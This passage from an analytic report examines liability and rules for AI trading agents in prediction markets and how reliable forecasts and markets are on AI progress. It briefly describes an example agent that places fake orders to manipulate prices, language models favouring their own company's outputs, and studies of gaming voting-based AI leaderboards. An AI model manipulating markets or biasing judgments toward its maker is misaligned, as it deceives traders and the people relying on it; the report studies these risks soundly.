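Cline also argues that liability for controlling a violator fails because the CFTC must prove that the controller "knowingly induced" the violation. But under the statute the CFTC can instead prove that the controller "did not act in good faith", and courts have found bad faith where a firm had no reasonable system of supervision. The real difficulty is that someone must have committed the violation, and the only candidate here is software.

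A gap remains for people who are careless but not reckless and are not registered with the CFTC. Upstream scienter would fill it only by punishing them for outcomes they should have foreseen, which is close to negligence. Cline thinks the statute's phrase "manipulative or deceptive device or contrivance" is broad enough to allow this. But Congress took that language from securities law, where the Supreme Court held in 1976 that it does not cover negligence. The CFTC probably couldn't redefine fraud to include choosing an agent's reward badly, but it could write rules requiring tests and monitoring, then punish people who break them.

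### The safe harbor

Cline would reward careful firms with a rebuttable presumption that they lacked scienter. To qualify, a firm would have to:

- record its design choices and the manipulation risks it considered;
- keep records of training and test the agent for manipulation in simulated markets;
- monitor live trading, with automatic cutoffs and human review of flagged behavior;
- report important changes and warnings to the exchange.

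The records would be useful in our example because they would show whether the owner had tested for fake orders and when the first alert arrived. The presumption is less useful, because the CFTC already has to prove scienter and a rebuttable presumption may change little. If courts gave the presumption more weight, it could benefit a firm that had good paperwork but a bad agent.

Cline also wants exchanges to confirm, when they list a contract, that they hold these records for every large AI trader in it. But an exchange can't know who will trade a contract before it opens, and Kalshi lists far too many contracts to repeat the check each time. Approving each agent once, and again after major changes, would be simpler. Cline calls the costs modest, and they are for an AI company, but a Robinhood customer who rents an agent has no access to its training records, so the rule would have to require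 the developer or broker to keep them.

The CFTC seems unlikely to stretch existing law to settle who is responsible for an agent's trades. David Miller, its enforcement director, listed insider trading, manipulation and disruptive trading among his five priorities in March 2026, but also declared that "the era of regulation by enforcement is over", according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses CFTC Announcement of Enforcement Priorities* (2026). The agency's Innovation Task Force, created the same month, covers AI and autonomous systems. Levin and colleagues report that a separate advisory committee discussed AI in derivatives markets on August 20. Neither body can make binding rules, so neither can settle the question.

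### Rules for automated trading, and whether they work

Regulation AT, a proposal the CFTC abandoned in 2020, would have required trading firms themselves to carry out testing and maintain controls. A 2016 version applied to firms averaging at least 20,000 contracts a day. That threshold suited futures, which are often worth tens of thousands of dollars each. An agent could reach it in our market by spending $6,000 a day on 30-cent contracts. The principles that replaced the proposal put the duties on exchanges and let them choose the controls.

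The European Union regulates both investment firms and exchanges. Firms must test their algorithms before using them, monitor them in real time, review them every year, and have a kill switch that cancels all outstanding orders. Exchanges must be able to identify which orders come from algorithms, which algorithm generated each one, and who is responsible for it. EU law also defines market manipulation largely by its effects, so orders that give misleading signals can qualify without proof of intent, unless the trader shows a legitimate reason and follows accepted market practice. A regulator could therefore act against the owner in our example on the first day, unless the country treated the contract purely as a bet.

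The evidence on such controls is mixed. In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it, but the remaining $189 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended amount, went to an algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe before the trader canceled the order. In the United States, a rule requiring brokers to have pre-trade controls was already in force in 2012, when faulty software cost Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. These cases can't show how many accidents the rules prevented, because blocked orders rarely make the news.

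Researchers have better evidence on fees for traders who place many orders but complete few trades, a rule that would affect our agent. When Italy's stock exchange introduced one in 2012, the economists Sylvain Friederich and Richard Payne found that the number of shares on offer fell sharply and trades moved prices more. A similar fee in Norway had little effect on market quality, according to Kjell Jørgensen, Johannes Skjeltorp and Bernt Arne Ødegaard. Neither study measured whether spoofing declined. As in Italy, a fee could reduce the number of offers in prediction markets, where many contracts already have few, because it also applies to honest market makers who update their quotes.

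A kill switch requirement is probably the easiest of these rules to justify for event contracts, because it costs little and doesn't require anyone to decide what the agent intended. But somebody has to notice the behavior before they can stop it, and an owner who checked only the balance would think our agent's small, profitable trades were a success.

### Identifying agents

Cline proposes that exchanges look for automated trading through signs such as orders microseconds apart and "inhuman consistency" in timing. This would find fast scripts but, like Bitquery's test, miss AI agents that stop to research. Her more promising proposal would require traders who use AI above a set volume or frequency to report it and to disclose how they designed the agent's objective and trained it.

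Brokers could supply some of this information already. Robinhood's customers open separate accounts for their agents, so the company knows which orders come from agents and could attach a label that only the exchange and regulators see. The CFTC will collect owners' identities from January 2027, but these wouldn't reveal that 10,000 owners were using the same model, which matters if its copies make the same mistakes or learn the same tactic. To show which owners share a model, the label would need to name the model and its version as well as the owner.

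Work on general standards has started outside finance. In February 2026, the US standards agency NIST published a concept paper on identifying AI agents and controlling what they may access. A technical standard could make labels harder to fake, but an owner who wants to hide an agent can still let it trade through an ordinary account. Mandatory labels would therefore work best for honest owners and large brokers. They would still help trace accidents and shared errors, but surveillance and the courts would have to deal with deliberate manipulators.

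## How reliable markets are on questions about AI

People also bet on which company will have the best AI model next month, when a lab will release its next model, and when machines will match people at most kinds of work. Since 2021, forecasters have underestimated AI progress more often than overestimated it, but nearly all the evidence for this comes from panels and surveys. Real-money markets on AI have settled too few independent questions to show how accurate they are.

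### What people trade and forecast

Polymarket regularly runs markets on which company will have the top-ranked AI model on a given day. The January 2026 market had 25 contracts and $29.0 million in volume, according to Accrue's *Which company has the best AI model end of January?*, which copies Polymarket's data. That was almost four times the $7.5 million listed for the November market in Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of November?*, but only 1 percent of Kalshi's volume on its record Saturday in September.

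Much of this trading was on companies that were unlikely to win. The contract on Meituan, a Chinese delivery company that also develops AI models, accounted for $7.5 million of January's total and ended worthless. In November, $2.7 million went through the contract on the French company Mistral, which also lost. If these totals count potential payouts, as most volume figures do, buying a million contracts at a tenth of a cent each adds $1 million to the volume but costs only $1,000.

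Traders also bet on company events. In June 2026, Polymarket Explorer's *Will xAI have the best AI model on October 31?* listed an 83 percent chance that Anthropic would have the best model at the end of that month, with $1.88 million traded. It also listed a 59 percent chance that Anthropic's valuation would reach $1.75 trillion by the end of the year, with $332,000 traded. These totals measure past trading, not how much someone could buy today without moving the price.

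Regulation and general AI are harder to turn into clear questions. A 2026 forecasting contest on Metaculus asks whether the United States will adopt a federal law or an executive order on AI safety that year, according to a reader's comment on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Whoever resolves the question may have to decide whether an order on a topic such as children's use of chatbots concerns "AI safety". On general AI, one panel's question for 2030 depends on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that it exists, and another depends on whether most of the panel's members agree that it does. Both questions are resolved by people's opinions, which may lag behind what the machines can do.

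### What panels and surveys got wrong

In 2021, the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt paid skilled forecasters to predict AI scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, and MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects. They expected the best MATH score to be about 13 percent by mid-2022, but it reached 50 percent. Forecasters in the follow-up contest for 2023 again predicted scores that were too low, and AI experts were further off than the forecasters, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025).

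A larger project, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, collected predictions from 169 experts and superforecasters in 2022. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to four AI results that later happened:

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
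| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups' forecasts were too low, and this time the superforecasters' were further off. One mistake about how fast language models would improve could explain all four results, so they may not be separate failures. The same people were too optimistic about green hydrogen and machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't simply skeptical of new technology.

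Forecasts for 2025 were more mixed. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025) describes a survey of 421 people that ran from November 2024 to January 2025. Their combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. People overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test. The best score was already 72 percent when they made their forecasts, and many predicted a score near 90. The actual result was closer to 80, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, which describes the shortfall as "slightly puzzling" because the forecasters' reasons had been good.

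In 2026, AI again progressed faster than forecasters expected. The research organization METR measures AI by how long the software tasks it can complete would take a skilled person. In a survey that opened on April 20, when the record at an 80 percent success rate was 1.5 hours, the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that more than seven months of the year remained.

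The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous problems that each carry a $1 million prize. AI proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. The experts thought such a result more likely than not, so their error was about timing. Spread evenly over the 15 years to 2040, their 60 percent would be about 4 percent a year.

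The Riemann proof was one of many mathematical results that came in quick succession. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months. The previous record for a full year was four. Progress was also abrupt on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar game-like environments. The best models scored under 1 percent when the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup.

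Forecasters have therefore mostly underestimated what AI can do, with SWE-bench Verified as a clear exception. They can't safely correct for this by raising every estimate, because that would have made the 2025 survey's benchmark forecasts less accurate. Broader predictions have a middling record. The annual State of AI Report counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among the 69 predictions it made from 2018 to 2025. It grades its own predictions, and because it scores them as hits or misses, its 48 percent hit rate could reflect either poor judgment or a preference for bold claims.

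Forecasts of when general AI will arrive can't be checked against outcomes yet, but they have changed a lot. Benjamin Todd reports in *Shrinking AGI timelines* (2025) that the average estimate on Metaculus fell from 50 years away to five within four years. Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expect it much later. In spring 2026, their median forecast was an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that general AI exists. If that happens, they put the chance of it happening by 2050 at 50 percent, which implies only about a 40 percent chance overall by that date.

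### Why real-money markets have hardly been tested

None of the forecasts above came from a real-money market, and traders might have done better. A survey counts everyone's answer equally, but in a market, someone who was sure in 2022 that AI would soon win Olympiad gold could have made a lot of money betting against people who thought the chance was 2 percent.

The monthly "best model" contracts, the most obvious track record to check, provide little evidence of reliability. Suppose the favorite trades at 83 cents every month for a year. If that price is accurate, about two of the twelve favorites should lose, but anywhere from zero to four losses would be unremarkable. If the favorites' true chance were only 70 percent, three or four would lose on average, so a year of results could easily fail to reveal the error.

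Counting every company's contract separately makes the market look far more accurate than it is. Suppose a month has 25 contracts, with the favorite at 60 cents, one rival at 40 cents and the other 23 near zero. If the rival wins, the average Brier score is still an excellent 0.029, because traders were right about 23 companies that had almost no chance. A fair test would treat each month as one question and compare the market's prices with a simple rule, such as predicting that last month's leader will stay ahead.

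### Staff who know the answer

Hundreds of people at an AI company may know a release date before the public does. In December 2025, a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by December 13. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, and Drew's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* reports that four of the accounts together made over $13,000. A rumor or a good guess could explain those bets, but OpenAI has confirmed another case. It fired an employee who had "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets", according to an internal message quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. The company did not name the employee or describe the trades. The same report mentions 77 suspicious positions in 60 wallets around OpenAI events, though judging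 trades by timing alone will also flag some lucky traders.

In the largest case, federal prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer, with fraud and money laundering in May 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges in *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* that he used an internal data tool to risk about $2.75 million on Polymarket in late 2025 and made about $1.2 million. In September he asked the court to dismiss the charges, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

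The account first drew attention for its bets on Google's annual list of popular searches, 22 of 23 of which were correct. Gizmodo's *Polymarket User Accused of $1 Million Insider Trade on Google Search Markets* reports that the account had also made over $150,000 by picking the exact day Google launched its Gemini 3.0 model. The Justice Department's announcement doesn't mention Gemini.

Defenders of these markets reply that insiders make prices more accurate. The platforms have courted people with inside information, arguing that their bets are a useful "signal", according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. Laboratory evidence partly supports this claim about accuracy. In experiments from 1982, the economists Charles Plott and Shyam Sunder found that trading could spread insiders' knowledge to everyone else through the price.

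Insider trading costs other traders money. Suppose a contract has a 50 percent chance of resolving Yes, and one order in ten comes from an insider who knows the answer, while the rest are random. Insiders buy Yes only when the answer is Yes and sell it only when the answer is No, so to break even a market maker has to charge 55 cents for Yes and pay only 45. An outsider whose research puts the chance at 54 percent can't profit at those prices, and so has less reason to do the research. Insiders therefore make the price more accurate once they trade, often in the last few days, but may make it less accurate in the months before, which matter more to anyone planning around a release.

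### Contracts settled by a leaderboard

Polymarket settles its "best AI model" contracts using scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the one they prefer, rather than anyone's considered judgment of which model is best. The company with the highest score at a set time wins. According to Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?*, the final tiebreaker is alphabetical order, so Google would beat xAI. If Chatbot Arena is down, traders wait until it comes back.

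Developers can influence the score. Singh and colleagues found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on the site before releasing Llama 4. Choosing the highest-scoring of many versions raises the published score even if all are equally good. With ten equal versions and a typical measurement error of 5 points, the highest score will be almost 8 points too high on average. That can be enough to change the winner when the top models are close.

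Outsiders could also manipulate the rankings. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), Huang and colleagues showed that an attacker could identify the model behind an anonymous answer more than 95 percent of the time. In a simulation, an attacker with this ability needed roughly a thousand votes to change the rankings. The site's developers worked with the researchers on defenses.

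AI companies want the top position on the leaderboard for publicity, which is worth far more to them than winning a Polymarket contract, so most of their influence on the rankings would exist without any betting. Traders who understand this influence can allow for it, so the price may forecast the leaderboard very accurately but still be a poor guide to which model would be most useful to a hospital or a programmer.

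Benchmark contracts have a similar problem if their rules leave out details. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup. With a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, it scored 100 percent, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). A contract that paid if any model passed 90 percent by the end of the year could have resolved yes or no, depending on which setup its rules named.

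### Agents with old knowledge or a stake in the result

A language model gets most of its information from training text that ends months before anyone uses the model. That gap matters a great deal for questions about AI, though little for ones about football rules. An agent with no information after April 20, 2026 would have put METR's record at 1.5 hours, less than half the figure published 18 days later. An agent whose information ended in March would have described ARC-AGI-3 as a test that AI could barely attempt.

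Web searches can fix this if the agent looks for the right thing. An agent's general sense of how fast AI advances is harder to fix, because it comes from years of text written when progress was slower. This may make agents underestimate AI, but that is still a guess because the main live tests don't report results on AI questions separately. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the best systems now match superforecasters across all subjects, but superforecasters gave Olympiad gold a 2.3 percent chance. Copies of one model would also share any bias.

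An agent may also favor the company that made its model. If Robinhood's customers let agents built on OpenAI and Anthropic models trade event contracts, some of those agents could bet on whether OpenAI or Anthropic has the best model. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that language models tend to rate their own writing above other writing that people consider equally good. This bias in judging text may not carry over to forecasts. A researcher could check by asking models from rival companies for probabilities on the same "best model" contracts.

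The bias could matter more when models judge which forecasts were right. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews ten predictions about AI that its author scored with a lot of help from AI models, including Anthropic's Fable. One prediction was that AI would play Pokémon or a similar video game at least as well as a typical ten-year-old. Another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, finished Pokémon Red in May but took about 112,000 steps, so whether the prediction came true is partly a matter of opinion. Nothing suggests that Fable was unfair, but an exchange would invite suspicion of bias if it used a company's model to settle a contract on that company.

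Developers have more direct influence because they choose when to release a model. A company is unlikely to delay a product worth billions to profit from a contract with a few million dollars of volume, but an employee who can push a launch from 11 p.m. to the next morning might do so. Release-date contracts therefore resemble the mention markets that worried the CFTC, where one person can decide the result.

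### Contracts that take ten years

Many of the most important questions about AI won't have answers for years, and waiting costs money. Suppose an event has a 90 percent chance of happening within ten years, and a contract pays $1 at the end of that time if it does. If money earns 5 percent a year elsewhere, the contract is worth

0.90 / 1.05¹⁰ = $0.55

Someone who read that price as a probability would think the event barely more likely than not. The No contract is worth 0.10 / 1.05¹⁰, or 6 cents. Together, the Yes and No contracts are worth 61 cents today, but traders have to put up a dollar to create them.

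A trader who accepts the 90 percent estimate will buy Yes only at 55 cents or less, and No only at 6 cents or less, which means a Yes price of at least 94 cents. Between those two Yes prices the trader does nothing, so the price is unlikely to end up at 55 cents. If everyone agrees about the chance, an old or carelessly set price in that range can stay there for years. For two people to trade and hold their contracts to the end, their estimates have to differ by at least 63 percentage points. Some people will trade on smaller disagreements because they hope to sell early, but they are then betting on other traders' opinions.

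By the same reasoning, long-term prices should be too close to 50 cents, since correcting a price that is too far from zero or a dollar ties up the most money for the smallest gain. Lionel Page and Robert Clemen found this pattern in 1,787 markets on Intrade, an older exchange. With more than 100 days to go, prices were off by 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points.

Kalshi and Polymarket now pay interest on some open positions, at about 3.25 and 4 percent respectively in early 2026. For a trader who could earn 5 percent elsewhere, these rates would raise the value of the ten-year contract from 55 cents to about 76 and 81 cents, respectively. The exchanges introduced interest too recently to tell from long contracts whether it works, so the economist Caleb Maresca tested it with AI traders in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, published in February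 2026.

Maresca ran 400 markets with ten GPT-5.2 agents in each. Each market was on an event with a true chance of either 5 or 95 percent, and would settle in either four days or two years. Agents could put their remaining money into a safe investment that returned 8 percent over two years or a risky one that returned an average of 20 percent over the same period.

| | Four days, no interest | Two years, no interest | Two years, with interest |
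|---|---|---|---|
| Average price error, percentage points | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Share of wealth in contracts | 75% | 17% | 62% |
| Gap between best offers, cents | 1.3 | 2.7 | 2.3 |

The longer wait added 0.72 points to the error, far less than the 6 points that theory predicted, and interest removed about 83 percent of that increase. The 83 percent estimate is imprecise, as the data are consistent with anything from about an eighth to all of the increase. The effect on participation is much clearer and may matter more, because, as Maresca points out, thin markets are easier to manipulate.

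These results are encouraging for two-year contracts but not for ten-year ones. A guaranteed dollar paid in two years is worth about 8 cents less today when discounted at 4 percent a year, while one paid in ten years is worth 39 cents less at 5 percent. The experiment also gave every agent good evidence about the true probability for free, whereas in a real market on general AI, somebody would have to do years of research for a profit that might arrive in the 2040s. It also left out cautious agents, and cautious traders would be the first to avoid a long contract.

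### Catastrophes and the changing value of money

Paying traders interest cannot correct the price of a contract that pays if AI kills everyone, because the buyer can never collect. Yes is worth nothing even to someone who thinks the chance is 50 percent, and No pays a full dollar in every future where anybody can spend it. The price of Yes should therefore be close to zero whatever traders believe, so a low price is not evidence that the risk is low.

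This is the extreme form of a more general problem. An extra dollar is worth more to people when they are poor than when they are rich, so traders will pay more for a contract that pays in hard times. Let p be the probability of Yes, and let k be the value of an extra dollar if Yes happens, divided by its value if No happens. A trader with no other reason to prefer either side is willing to buy or sell at

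price = pk / (pk + 1 − p)

For an event with a 30 percent chance, this gives:

| If the event happens | k | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody survives | 0 | 0 cents |
| AI makes most traders much richer | 0.5 | 18 cents |
| Traders are about as well off as before | 1 | 30 cents |
| AI puts many traders out of work | 2 | 46 cents |

The value of k hardly matters for a contract on next month's leaderboard, but it could matter a great deal for one on general AI, and traders don't know whether it would be above or below 1. A contract on general AI could trade at 30 cents because traders expect a boom and think general AI quite likely, or because they fear for their jobs and think it fairly unlikely.

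People who expect a catastrophe can still bet on it if they receive the money first. In 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan paid the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 2030. The bet is effectively a loan at about 5.5 percent a year above inflation, and it works because Yudkowsky could spend the $100 right away. An exchange like Kalshi can't easily copy it, because it holds both traders' money until the contract settles. If it released the money early, it would have to trust that a trader who expects the world to end would save enough to repay it.

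Long-term interest rates are an indirect way to measure what investors expect from AI. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* that people would save less if they expected AI to bring either great wealth or extinction, which would raise those rates. The bond market is far larger than any prediction market, and lenders earn interest while they wait. But government borrowing and many other things also move interest rates, and a rise wouldn't show whether investors expected wealth or extinction.

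### Asking shorter questions

Exchanges can avoid several of these problems by listing short contracts with precise rules. Over one month, 5 percent annual interest takes less than half a cent off a 90-cent contract. Money will probably be worth about the same whichever company leads in January. A contract can name the benchmark, the setup, the date and what happens in a tie. It can also exclude scores from private test versions by requiring a model that the public can use.

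Short contracts make inside information a bigger problem, though, because many people at OpenAI know what the company will release next week but not what it will release in 2036. Contracts that run for six months to two years may be the best compromise for questions about capabilities, since they close before discounting distorts prices much and open before most staff know the result. METR's time horizon and ARC-AGI-3 would both have suited such contracts in early 2026, and both moved enough within the year that traders who understood the trend could have profited.

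Accuracy on short-term questions still doesn't show whose forecasts about the distant future to trust. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on the 38 questions that had resolved barely correlated with their views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100. The most and least accurate groups also had very similar scores, so any connection would have been hard to detect. The next group of questions will resolve in 2030, including the one about Bostrom, to which superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent.
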